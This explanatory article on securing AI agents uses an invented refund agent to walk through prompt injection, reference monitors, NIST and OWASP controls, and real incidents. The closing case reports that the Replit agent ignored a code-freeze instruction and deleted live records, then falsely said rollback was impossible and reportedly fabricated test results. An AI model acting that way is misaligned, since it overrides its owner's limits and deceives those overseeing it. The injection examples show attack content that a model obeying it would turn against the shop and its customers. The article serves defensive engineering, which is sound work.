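# Defence in depth for AI systems that take actions: why single controls fail and how to build enforcement that cannot be bypassed

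## What defence in depth means when a model chooses the actions

Defence in depth means putting several controls between a possible error or attack and the harm it could do, so that no single failure is enough to cause that harm. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term broadly, as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up "variable barriers across multiple layers and missions of the organization". A bank practises it when a teller, a withdrawal limit and a vault all stand between a thief and the cash.

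Engineers now need the same strategy for AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A chatbot's mistake gives someone a wrong sentence to read, but an agent's mistake can cause an effect, which is a change or disclosure outside the model, such as a payment, a deleted record or a message to the wrong person. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

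### The loop, and an agent that pays refunds

A language model alone cannot act. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of agents with operating systems, describes it as a function from a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no lasting state. Developers turned this function into an agent by wrapping it in a software loop. The software gives the model some text and a list of tools, and the model returns a tool call, a structured request to run one of those tools. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model chooses again. Li and colleagues trace the loop to research systems such as ReAct and Toolformer, which interleaved reasoning with tool calls; later systems took the human out of each step.

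Take an invented online shop that runs a refund agent with four tools.

| Tool | What the software does | What reaches the outside world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read email | Fetches a customer's message | Nothing, but a stranger's text comes in |
| Look up order | Fetches an order record | Nothing yet, but private data comes in |
| Issue refund | Sends money through the payment provider | A payment, up to $200 under the shop's rules |
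| Send reply | Emails a customer | A message, and possibly a disclosure |

A customer emails that a $38 lamp arrived broken. The software combines the email, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the tool descriptions into one text. The model outputs a call to look up the order. The software fetches the record and appends it to the text. The model then outputs a call to refund $38, and the payment provider moves the money. The cycle repeats once more to send the customer a reply.

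Ordinary code moves the money, not the model, so the shop can add a check there. But the model chooses its next action from text that includes every email and tool result, so strangers can influence what it does by writing some of that text.

Many agents do much more than the refund agent, which is deliberately small but still has substantial security problems. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent partly as a system that keeps state over many turns and carries out plans through sequences of actions, and notes that agents increasingly work with other agents.

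### Prompt injection and the SQL comparison

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. Natanzi and Tang call it indirect when the instruction sits in outside content, such as a web page, an email or a tool result, that the application itself adds to the prompt. They distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. The refund agent risks indirect injection with every message it reads, because anyone who knows the shop's address can write to it. A customer can complain about a lamp, then add a line worded as if it came from the shop's manager.

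Web developers know a similar problem as SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and a carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command. If that input contains fragments of SQL, the database engine parses them as part of the command, and the visitor may be able to read or alter the whole database.

Parameterised queries, rather than better recognition of malicious input, cured SQL injection. The program writes the command with gaps in it, the database engine fixes the command's structure, and the visitor's words then fill the gaps purely as values, so nothing the visitor types can become a command. NIST's catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, lists parameterised interfaces because they keep data separate from code. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band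 Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) finds that "detection lost and structure won" in cross-site scripting too, where attackers plant executable content in web pages.

Developers can't parameterise a prompt as they would a SQL query, because SQL has a grammar and a parser that applies it, while the refund agent's system prompt and the customer's email are both just language. Developers train models to follow instructions, and an instruction in an email looks much like an instruction anywhere else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Developers can label the untrusted part of a prompt, which David C grants makes attacks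 harder, but the label is just more text for the model, and no parser enforces it. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and co-workers in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably produced a usable separation between instructions and data.

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. This judgement about current models is unproven and research continues, but it is the sensible assumption for anyone who has to deploy an agent now. David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, in which an unprivileged outsider induces a privileged program to use its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the designer should ask what the worst outcome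 would be if the attacker held the agent's tools directly. With the refund agent's tools, a stranger could look up orders, send money and write to customers in the shop's name.

### Ten filters on one path

Teams usually respond to this first by adding filters, but a filter protects only the path it is placed on. Suppose the shop puts ten filters on incoming email, each of which looks for text that resembles an instruction. The shop's order form also has a box for delivery notes, and the agent sees whatever the customer typed there when it looks up the order. That text never passes through the email filters, so they give no protection on this second path, however many the shop adds.

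A control on one kind of output also leaves other kinds unchecked. For example, a human approval step on refunds does not stop the model from sending a reply that contains another customer's home address.

Chu states as a theorem that a control at one part of an agent's architecture has no power to detect an attack confined to another part. (Chu calls these parts "layers", but here, as elsewhere in security, a layer is a control that can stop a harmful effect even when other controls have failed.) This is intuitive, since a detector cannot react to something that never enters its input, but teams do overlook it. Li and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents and found that access checks sat inside individual tools, so a file write that the file tool blocked still succeeded through the shell, the agent's general command line.

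Having several controls is still worthwhile. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) holds that effective security for agents requires several complementary mechanisms. A new layer complements the others if it covers a path they miss, or if it still works when they fail on a path they share. Strengthening enforcement is a different job, which means ensuring that a given check cannot be avoided, altered or misunderstood. Computer security has had a precise account of how to do that for more than fifty years.

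### Anderson's reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time, and some of them would write and run their own programs on it. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders out. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, examined the threat from malicious users who already had legitimate access. It concluded that the defence had to be part of whatever controlled the execution of programs.

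The central idea of *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) is the reference monitor. Every time a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson credits the idea to earlier work by Lampson, Graham and Denning, and others. The report's lasting contribution was three requirements for any mechanism that implements a reference monitor.

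The mechanism must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. In the refund agent, this means the payment provider accepts refund requests only from the checking component.

It must be tamperproof, because a check that an attacker can alter gives no protection. For the shop, the agent must have no tool that can change the refund rules, the code that applies them or the credentials it uses.

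It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A shop can meet this requirement with a short program that checks the amount, the order and the recipient against written rules, but would struggle to meet it with a second language model acting as judge.

Anderson showed how a real system failed all three. On the Honeywell 635 computer, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system, GCOS III, to read or write files, and most of GCOS III ran with that confinement suspended, so the check did not always apply. Even if GCOS III itself is counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. On tampering, Anderson noted only that several penetration exercises had succeeded.

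Li and colleagues observe that an operating system assumes a running program may be hostile, whereas agent developers have treated the model as a cooperative component. They find that rules written into a prompt meet none of Anderson's three criteria. Suppose the $200 limit exists only as a sentence in the refund agent's system prompt. Nothing forces the model to apply that sentence before each refund, any email can add text that competes with it, and nobody can test a large neural network on every message a customer might write.

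Anderson was also explicit that a reference monitor depends on the system having correctly identified its users, on the hardware working, and on other measures protecting the equipment and the communication lines. The monitor only enforces a list of permissions. Someone else has to decide whether the list is wise, which is a large problem for agents.

### Four design principles from 1975

Three years after Anderson's report, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles for protection mechanisms. Narisetty et al. apply four of them to agents, and Kim et al. count two of those four, least privilege and complete mediation, among the foundations of agent security.

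*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object, with no path around the check. It extends Anderson's "always invoked" requirement to the whole life of a system, including start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also calls for caution about reusing the result of an earlier check. When the refund agent's software retries a refund after a network failure, the refund goes through the check again, because the shop may have frozen the order in the meantime.

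*Least privilege* gives each program only the permissions its job requires. The refund agent can return money to the card that paid for an order, but it has no credential for paying a new recipient.

*Fail-safe defaults* refuse access unless a rule permits it. This is partly because a wrongly refused customer complains, while a permission granted by mistake can go unnoticed for years. If the refund agent's check crashes, times out or finds no rule for a request, the system pays nothing. Engineers call this failing closed.

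The principle of *economy of mechanism* is to use the simplest design that does the job, because ordinary use rarely exposes flaws in a protection mechanism and people have to find them by inspection. The shop therefore keeps its refund rules in one short module instead of scattering them through four tools and a prompt.

The principles reduce convenience, least privilege most of all, because an agent with few permissions will sometimes fail at a legitimate task that its designers did not foresee.

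### What the model can promise and what software can

Defences for agents fall into two families. Model-level defences depend on a model recognising or refusing something; they include safety training, system prompts, and classifiers that screen text for attacks. Outside enforcement is ordinary software that restricts the agent's actions regardless of what the model outputs. Its main part is usually a policy check, which allows or denies each tool call under written rules. Narisetty and colleagues call the two families in-band and out-of-band, after the channel that carries both instructions and data. Natanzi and Tang draw a similar line between model-level robustness and deterministic controls.

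A model-level defence can make harmful actions rarer, and it can judge things that are hard to write down as rules, such as whether a reply is misleading or a complaint makes sense. But it cannot guarantee that every attack will fail, and an attacker who can send the refund agent a hundred emails needs only one of them to work. Narisetty and colleagues recount how attackers who knew the design of twelve published defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They still consider some of these defences useful as one layer among several, because they hold simpler attacks to low success rates.

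Enforcement outside the model can set limits that hold whatever the model decides. If the code that calls the payment provider rejects any amount above $200, no single refund through that code can exceed $200, even if the email persuades the model to request more or the model misreads it. A reviewer can confirm this by reading the code. David C advises designers to concentrate on safeguards like this, which constrain what the system can do, and to rely less on keeping malicious text away from the model.

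The guarantee is real, but it covers only the path on which the check sits and only what the rule expresses. A second credential for the payment provider, forgotten in another script, would void it. A $190 refund for a lamp that arrived in perfect condition would break no limit. Refusing that refund would require knowing where the claim came from and what the shop would want done about it. *Kairos* (2026), a design for controlling agents at the boundary of the host computer, concedes that a monitor can often only approximate the origin of data and cannot specify intent in advance. A check that must either allow or refuse each refund will therefore refuse some honest customers or pay some dishonest ones. *Kairos* delays the decision until an effect is about to become irreversible, so that more evidence can arrive, but this does not remove the uncertainty.

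Someone also has to write the rules and make sure there are enough of them. Even if perfectly enforced, a limit of $200 per refund permits forty $200 refunds in an afternoon unless another rule limits their number.

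## What NIST SP 800-53 and the OWASP standards require

A shop that wants to know whether its refund agent has enough rules, and whether anything enforces them, can start from requirements that others have already written and debated. NIST publishes SP 800-53, the catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies work from and many companies also use. OWASP, an open community of security practitioners, publishes the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) for web applications and, since 2026, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS).

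Only the last of these, from OWASP, was written with language models in mind. The older two are still useful because much of their content covers how a program should handle requests from parties it has no reason to trust, and a tool call is such a request. None of the three is an assessment of a particular agent, so a reviewer has to pick the requirements that apply to the effects the agent can cause, then turn each one into a question with a checkable answer.

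### NIST's controls, applied to a refund

The current release of SP 800-53 is 5.2.0, which NIST issued on 27 August 2025. It added a few items on other subjects and updated the explanatory text of the design principles in SA-8, but it did not change the wording of the requirements relevant here.

Each control consists of a short requirement and a discussion, often followed by optional enhancements, which NIST numbers in parentheses. Many requirements contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. AC-25, for instance, requires a reference monitor for whichever access control policies the organisation names. The shop can therefore require one for refunds but not for its newsletter. It could also meet the wording of the control by naming a trivial policy, so a reviewer should first check how the shop filled in the blanks.

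The most basic control, AC-3, is access enforcement. It requires the system to enforce approved authorisations for subjects to access objects. Subjects are users or processes acting for them, and objects include files, records and devices. The refund agent's process is a subject, and the order records and the payment account are objects. AC-6 adds least privilege.

An agent can satisfy both controls and still leak private data. For example, if it has permission to read Alice's order and to email Bob, it can email Alice's address to Bob, and a separate check of each permission will pass. AC-4, information flow enforcement, covers this case. NIST says that, unlike AC-3, it regulates where information can travel rather than who may access it.

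Two enhancements to AC-3 treat the same problem as a question of how much discretion a subject has. Under discretionary access control, a subject may choose to pass on information it has legitimately obtained. In an agent, the model's output determines whether this happens. Under mandatory access control, the subject cannot pass the information to unauthorised recipients, hand its privileges to others or change the access rules. NIST warns that people can circumvent such a policy unless the system applies it uniformly, and requires an implementation that meets the reference monitor concept. The policy applies only within the system, so the shop's software cannot control what Bob does with the address once the email has been sent.

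Two further controls concern separation. SC-7, boundary protection, requires an organisation to monitor and control communications at the system's external interfaces and at key internal ones. One of its enhancements denies network traffic by default and allows it by exception. The refund agent's machine might then be allowed to reach only the shop's refund service, order database and mail gateway. SC-3 requires an organisation to isolate security functions from everything else, so the refund rules would run in a different process from the agent's loop, under an account that the agent cannot use. An enhancement to SC-3 specifies layered security functions, in which lower layers do not depend on the correctness of higher ones. A spending limit at the payment provider, for example, should still work when the shop's own check has a bug.

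PL-8(1), the enhancement that NIST calls defence in depth, requires the organisation to allocate controls to chosen locations and architectural layers and to ensure that they operate in a coordinated and mutually reinforcing way. Layering makes an attacker defeat several controls. Coordination is easier to neglect, and NIST's discussion of PL-8(1) mentions lockouts and cascading alarms as consequences of poor coordination. For example, the shop's policy check might correctly refuse a refund, the agent might try again sixty times, and the payment provider might react to the burst by suspending the shop's account. Each control would have worked as intended, but one malicious email would have stopped refunds for every customer.

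AC-25 turns Anderson's reference monitor into a control, with the same three requirements. NIST describes the mechanism as a key component of an operating system. For the refund agent, the service that holds the payment credential takes the place of the operating system, and the agent takes the place of a user's program.

PL-8(1) is about how many controls there are, where they sit and how they work together, while AC-25 is about the quality of a single control. The shop could have ten well-placed controls with no reference monitor among them, or an excellent reference monitor with no other control to limit the damage if someone writes a bad rule.

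SA-8 requires the organisation to apply security engineering principles of its choosing, and its enhancements offer more than thirty. Several, including least common mechanism, restate the 1975 principles of Saltzer and Schroeder. Five principles in SA-8 bear most directly on the refund agent:

| Principle in SA-8 | What it asks | In the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted components | A component is at least as trustworthy as whatever depends on it requires | If the $200 limit depends on the model's obedience, someone must show that the model is that reliable |
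| Least common mechanism | Users share as little security-critical machinery as possible | One faulty shared library should not open both the refund check and the mail check |
| Continuous protection | No gap opens in the protection of the enforcing parts | The check also applies during restarts, retries and maintenance |
| Secure failure and recovery | Neither a failure nor the recovery from it breaks the policy | A crashed check pays nothing, and a restarted one does not pay the backlog unchecked |
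| Predicate permission | Several authorised parties consent to a highly critical operation | Two employees agree before an exceptionally large payment |

The trusted-components principle conflicts most with common practice. It allows a model in any part of the system, but requires the shop to show that each component deserves the reliance placed on it. Putting "never refund more than $200" in a system prompt does not show that the shop can rely on the model to enforce that limit.

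### What the High baseline leaves out

Federal agencies rate each system by the harm that a security failure would cause, then start from the matching Low, Moderate or High baseline instead of applying the whole catalogue. Each baseline is a preselected set of controls, which NIST publishes in a companion volume, SP 800-53B. The controls above are spread unevenly across the baselines.

| Control | Low | Moderate | High |
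| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AC-3, access enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SC-7, boundary protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SA-8, engineering principles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | No | Yes | Yes |
| AC-6, least privilege | No | Yes | Yes |
| PL-8, security architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| SC-3, isolation of security functions | No | No | Yes |
| PL-8(1), defence in depth | No | No | No |
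| AC-25, reference monitor | No | No | No |

A system can therefore meet the High baseline without a reference monitor. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, an online reference entry for the control, shows that it is also absent from the privacy baseline and the three baselines for industrial control systems. PL-8's explicit defence-in-depth enhancement is missing from all three main baselines too, although PL-8 itself requires Moderate and High systems to have a documented security architecture. SA-8 is marked "Yes", but it is a weaker requirement than that suggests because the organisation chooses which principles to apply.

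Baselines are starting points, and NIST expects organisations to add controls where their risks call for them, so leaving reference monitors out of the baselines doesn't mean NIST thinks they are unimportant. NIST probably left them out because the control requires complete analysis and testing. Few organisations could show that they had completely analysed the access control of a commercial operating system, and a baseline that hardly anyone can meet is of little use.

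That difficulty is much smaller for the refund agent. The shop only has to verify the code that decides whether money may leave, rather than an operating system's entire access control. That code might run to a few hundred lines, which a competent reviewer can read in an afternoon. It still relies on the operating system and the payment provider beneath it, just as Anderson's monitor relied on the hardware. Meeting the High baseline does not establish that the agent cannot bypass the check, so an organisation that deploys an agent with access to money should add PL-8(1) to its chosen baseline, along with AC-25 limited to the policies that govern irreversible effects.

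### Treating the model's output as an untrusted client

OWASP (2025) describes ASVS as an open security standard for web applications and web services. It was launched in 2008, and the latest stable edition is version 5.0.0, released in May 2025. Its requirements fall into three cumulative levels. Level 1 holds the most basic defences, roughly a fifth of the total. Level 2 is the target for most applications. Level 3 adds protections that are harder to build, many of them second lines of defence.

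The central idea for agents is the trusted service layer, a place where the application enforces its rules and an untrusted user cannot skip or alter them. A web shop's order page may refuse a negative quantity, but the page runs in the customer's browser, and the customer can change it or send a request without it, so the server has to check again. Requirement V2.2.2 places input validation at a trusted service layer and allows checks in the browser only as a convenience. V8.3.1, in the chapter on authorisation, requires the same layer for decisions about who may do what. Both requirements belong to Level 1, which OWASP treats as the minimum for any application.

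In an agent, the model's output takes the place of the untrusted browser. Suppose the model returns a call to refund $38 on order 5512, with an extra field marking the refund as approved by a manager. The refund service should handle the call as if a stranger had typed it. It should look up the order in the database, subtract earlier refunds from what the customer paid, and compare the result with the requested amount. It should ignore the approval field, because the model could have added it in response to text in a customer's email. Instructions in the system prompt, like checks in the browser, make valid requests more common, but the service must not rely on them.

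The comparison doesn't hold for identity. A browser's request normally arrives with a login session that identifies the user, but the model's output has no single author, because the customer's email, the order notes and the shop's instructions all influenced it. The software around the model has to attach the customer's identity to the call, and it can't rely on the email's "From" line for that identity, because anyone can forge it.

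Once the software has identified the customer, it should follow V8.3.3, which bases access to an object on the permissions of the originating user, not those of an intermediary acting for that user. This rule directly addresses the confused deputy problem. The refund agent may hold a credential that can open every order in the shop, but while it handles Alice's email it should be able to open only Alice's orders.

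Applied literally, though, the rule would block every refund, because the agent has permission to move money out of the shop's account but Alice does not. The April 2026 draft of AISVS's chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, handles this better. It requires the software to check the agent's own permissions and the user's delegated scope separately, and to deny the action if either is insufficient. Alice may request refunds on her own orders, and the agent may issue refunds up to $200. The software would therefore allow a $38 refund on Alice's lamp. It would deny her a $38 refund on Bob's order because the order is not hers, and a $900 refund on her sofa because the amount is over the agent's limit.

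The two standards also differ on how to pass on the user's authority. In ASVS's example, one service passes the user's own access token to the next. The AISVS draft has the software pass along a tamper-protected record of the user, session and permitted scope, and forbids the agent to use the user's credentials. This suits an agent better, because the user's access token would be one more thing an attacker could extract.

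V2.3.5 requires approval by more than one user for high-value operations such as large money transfers. NIST's AC-3(2), dual authorisation, similarly requires two authorised people to approve a privileged action. NIST suggests rotating those duties to make collusion harder, and cautions against requiring dual authorisation where safety depends on an immediate response. A single employee clicking "approve" on whatever the agent proposes satisfies neither requirement. The agent can prepare the request but can't count as one of the two approvers, because its judgement is what the two people are meant to check independently.

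V8.3.3 and V2.3.5 are Level 3 requirements, so an agent could meet Level 2 and still use one all-powerful credential for every customer, which is how a confused deputy comes about. The AISVS draft puts its rules on delegated authority at Level 2, which is a better priority for an agent that reads strangers' messages.

### One mechanism or many

ASVS appears to contradict the case for several layers. Version 4.0.3, the 2021 edition, required applications to use a single, well-vetted access control mechanism and pass all requests through it (V1.4.4). Version 5.0.0 dropped that sentence, but many security teams still design by it, and it is good advice. Under PL-8(1), however, an attacker should face several controls, so a reviewer who reads both might wonder whether the shop should have one check or five.

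The stated purpose of V1.4.4 is to avoid copied code and insecure alternative paths. Suppose the refund tool, the support staff's web page and a nightly script each contain their own copy of the refund rules. When the shop lowers its limit from $300 to $200, a developer changes two of the copies and forgets the script. An attacker can still get a $300 refund through the script, because a refund has to pass only one of the three mechanisms. These mechanisms are therefore not layers, since a refund would have to pass every layer.

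Let *A* be the set of refund requests that one check would allow and *B* the set that another would allow. If passing either check is enough to get a refund, the system allows *A* ∪ *B*, every request that at least one check accepts, so adding an alternative path can never shrink the set of permitted refunds. If a request must pass both checks, the system allows *A* ∩ *B*, only the requests that both accept, so adding a mandatory check can never enlarge that set.

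Suppose the shop's policy check allows refunds of up to $200 to the card that paid. The shop also asks its payment provider to cap each refund at $500 and each day's total at $2,000. Normally both checks apply, so no refund can exceed $200. If a bug makes the policy check approve everything, the provider's limits still hold, and a day's loss cannot exceed $2,000. An old script with its own credential for a different, uncapped account would bypass both checks.

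The two requirements are compatible because a system can have several boundaries between the model and the effect, with one mandatory mechanism at each. Every tool call passes through a single policy check at the boundary between the agent and the shop's tools. Every payment, whoever requested it, passes through another control at the boundary between the shop and the payment provider.

Requiring both checks also blocks every honest refund that either one wrongly refuses, because *A* ∩ *B* excludes it. And the arithmetic holds only when the checks work as written. If both use the same rule file, one bad edit can widen *A* and *B* together. NIST recognises that in distributed systems one component may make access decisions and another enforce them. It is often sensible for several enforcement points to consult one decision service, because this keeps the rules consistent. But the shop should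 keep at least one limit that does not come from that service. The provider's daily cap is a good candidate because it is crude, set by hand and outside the reach of the shop's software.

### Access decisions that no model may make

AISVS applies the philosophy of ASVS to AI systems. According to OWASP, version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in twelve chapters, including one on orchestration and agents. It has its own three levels, and most production systems should aim for at least Level 2. The refund agent belongs at Level 2 because it deals with customers and processes personal data.

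The April draft's most important rule for enforcement is that the application's own code or a policy engine (ordinary software that evaluates written rules), not the model, must make every access decision. The draft adds that model output, such as a statement that the user is allowed to do something, must not override or bypass the checks. An inventory of controls from the same drafting period, available on a Japanese translation site as *付録 D* (Appendix D), repeats the rule for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It lists letting model output override hard policy decisions as a common pitfall.

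OWASP revised the text heavily before release. The draft refers to a fourteenth chapter, but version 1.0 has only twelve, and an identifier used in April for tamper-evident audit logs now refers to rotating agents' credentials. Anyone writing the never-the-model rule into a contract should therefore take its wording and number from the released edition. The chapter's subject matter survived. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard's summary for security managers from the assurance firm LRQA, lists runtime authorisation, human approval for high-impact actions, tool isolation and kill switches among its contents.

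The rule clearly excludes a design in which the refund agent asks a second model whether a refund is acceptable and pays if the answer is yes. It leaves room for a second model that can only add refusals. For example, after ordinary code has established that a refund is permitted, a classifier could hold it back because the email looks suspicious. The classifier can't approve a refund that the code has refused, so an attacker who fools it gains no more than the written rules allow.

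A less obvious violation can occur when the model supplies an input to the rules. Suppose the shop's policy engine allows a refund when a field called "damage confirmed" is true, and the model fills in that field after reading the complaint. The model is then effectively making the decision, and an email that persuades it will get the refund approved. A reviewer should therefore trace every value in a rule to its source. The amount paid can come from the payment record and the delivery date from the courier, but evidence that the lamp was broken usually has to come from the customer's description or a photograph that the model interprets.

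The shop could stop giving automatic refunds for damage, or it could accept that the model's reading influences which refunds go out and cap the total with rules that don't depend on the model. The second option is reasonable for lamps. It would be a poor choice for an agent that releases medical records, because a single wrong disclosure is serious and no limit would contain the harm the way a spending limit does for refunds.

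The draft's Level 1 requirement for human approval also needs interpretation. It applies to privileged or irreversible actions, with examples that include financial transfers and external notifications. Read literally, that covers every refund and every reply, so the refund agent would save nobody any work. The draft lets organisational policy define high-risk decisions, so the shop can set a threshold. It should write down the threshold and the reason for it, because otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the shop made a deliberate exemption or ignored the requirement.

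The draft also calls for the software that runs the agent to limit time, spending and repeated actions, and it rejects a single token cap at the outer gateway as a substitute. It requires that credentials stay out of the model's context and tool call parameters, so that an email cannot persuade the model to disclose a payment key it has never seen. Both requirements complement the access rule.

### NIST's overlays for agents

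NIST has been preparing a set of SP 800-53 overlays for AI since 2025, which will eventually give US agencies official help in selecting controls for agents. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, adjusted for one kind of system. The project's name changed from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project page, proposes five use cases, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

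NIST has not published an overlay for agents. As of that October update, the project page offered a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. That outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), lists the agent volume last in the planned order of release and gives 2027 as the expected completion date for the series. NIST first aimed to release a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The outline moved the target to the third quarter, ending in June 2026, but the October page still listed no public draft. Organisations will not be required to use the overlays.

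OWASP has moved faster, announcing in September 2026 that it had received a donated Agent Control Standard to extend its guidance towards run-time enforcement (OWASP, 2026). It also introduced a new edition of its top ten risks for language model applications. Excessive agency, the risk that an agent has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task requires, now ranks third. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, said that expert judgement and incident records agree most clearly on this risk.

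### Criteria for the refund agent

OWASP wants every AISVS requirement to be verifiable and testable, and a reviewer can hold NIST's controls to the same standard. The running system's configuration and failed attempts to break a rule are better evidence than a written policy, which shows only what the shop intended. Many of these attempts don't need the model. For example, testers can send the worst tool call they can think of directly to the refund service and see whether it pays.

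| Requirement | Question to ask of the refund agent | Acceptable evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AC-3 and AC-6: enforced access, least privilege | What could someone do who held the agent's credentials? | Permission lists exported from the payment provider and the order database; refused test calls for every operation outside the agent's job |
| NIST AC-4: information flow | Can data from Alice's order reach Bob? | A test reply to Bob containing Alice's address, which the mail gateway blocks |
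| NIST SC-3: isolation of security functions | Can the agent change the refund rules or the code that applies them? | Separate accounts in the deployed configuration; failed attempts to write to the rules from the agent's account |
| NIST SC-7: boundary protection | What can the agent's machine connect to? | Network rules that deny by default; failed connections to unlisted addresses |
| NIST AC-25: reference monitor | Does every refund pass one check that a person can read in full? | A complete list of credentials that can move money; a signed review of all the check's code; tests for every rule |
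| NIST PL-8(1): defence in depth | If the policy check approves a $5,000 refund by mistake, what stops the payment? | A trial in a test environment with the policy check switched off, in which the provider's limit rejects the refund |
| NIST SA-8: secure failure and recovery | What does the shop pay while the check is down, and just after it restarts? | Logs of a forced crash and a forced timeout, with no unchecked payments |
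| ASVS 5.0.0 V2.2.2 and V8.3.1: trusted service layer | Which values in a tool call does the refund service accept without checking? | Hand-written tool calls with false amounts, recipients and approvals, all of which the service refuses |
| ASVS 5.0.0 V8.3.3: originating user's permissions | Whose orders can the agent open while it handles Alice's email? | A refused request for Bob's order; code showing that the customer's identity comes from a verified login |
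| ASVS 5.0.0 V2.3.5: multi-user approval | Which two people must agree to a payment above the shop's high-value threshold? | Records naming both people and the exact payment; a failed attempt with one approval |
| AISVS, April 2026 draft: no access decisions by the model | Could any text that the model outputs turn a refusal into a payment? | A list tracing each value in the refund rules to its source, with a written loss limit wherever the source is the model |

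## Cases in which a single control was routed around

Organisations have already made most of the mistakes that these criteria would catch. In each of the four cases below, someone relied on a control that a harmful request could still bypass. One case involves no language model. Only one case is reported to have destroyed data, and the owner got the data back.

### Loyalty points that only the app checked

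McDonald's lets customers collect points in a mobile app and exchange them for food. A security researcher who goes by BobDaHacker found that only the app, not the company's servers, checked whether a customer had enough points, PC Gamer reports.

As with a check in a web browser, a customer with some technical skill can bypass a check in the app by altering the app or sending requests without it. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues recurring software faults, lists this fault as CWE-602 and defines it as a server relying on the client (the program on the user's side) to carry out a mechanism that is supposed to protect the server.

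The harm from the loyalty scheme was a few free chicken nuggets, but McDonald's had made a similar mistake on its Feel-Good Design Hub, a platform that teams and agencies in 120 countries use for marketing materials. In Tom's Hardware's *Security researcher driven by free nuggets unearths McDonald's security flaw*, BobDaHacker says that only a client-side password protected it. A separate flaw let outsiders register accounts on the platform, which McDonald's intended only for employees and franchisees.

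McDonald's fixed the flaws, but a software engineer at the company was "too busy" to take the first report. TechRadar's *They weren't lovin' it* notes that researchers had no obvious way to report vulnerabilities. BobDaHacker eventually cold-called the company's headquarters.

A server-side check would have prevented this by looking up the customer's balance in the company's own records before issuing any food, whatever the app had sent. MITRE recommends repeating every client-side check on the server while keeping the client-side checks too, partly because they help detect attacks. If the server receives a request that an unmodified client would have rejected, somebody has probably modified the client.

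This is a reason to keep the $200 limit in the refund agent's system prompt even after the refund service enforces it. If a $900 request then reaches the service, either the model made an error or someone manipulated it, and the shop should check the email that came before the request.

In another MITRE example, the server performs a check but doesn't connect it to the action. It accepts one command to log a user in and another to change a user's address, without verifying that both concern the same user. Someone who controls the client can therefore change a stranger's address. An agent's software can easily make the same mistake, for example by verifying Alice's login at the start of a conversation and, twenty messages later, accepting a refund call for Bob's order.

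The pattern also occurs in equipment that can hurt people. MITRE cites OT:ICEFALL, a 2022 study that reported 56 vulnerabilities in industrial control products from ten vendors. Several vendors had left authentication to the client software. Power and water companies use products of this sort, and many of the vulnerabilities would have let an attacker stop the equipment or change the code it ran.

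### The Replit agent and the code freeze

Replit's platform lets users describe an application in ordinary language and have an agent write and run the code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an application with it. The agent could run commands on the application's database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

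Lemkin relied on a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Software companies often enforce a freeze in their release tools, which then reject any change. The "code and action freeze" reported by Fortune (2025) was only an instruction to the agent. By Lemkin's own account, published by SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce a true freeze, so no software would reject a command that contradicted the warnings.

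A second safeguard was missing. The application used one database for both development and live data, although Lemkin's team had assumed these were separate. The agent's commands therefore deleted real records.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the database, would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway. SaaStr says that the false answer nearly prevented the recovery, and that the agent gave it partly because it lacked access to Replit's backup documentation. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data.

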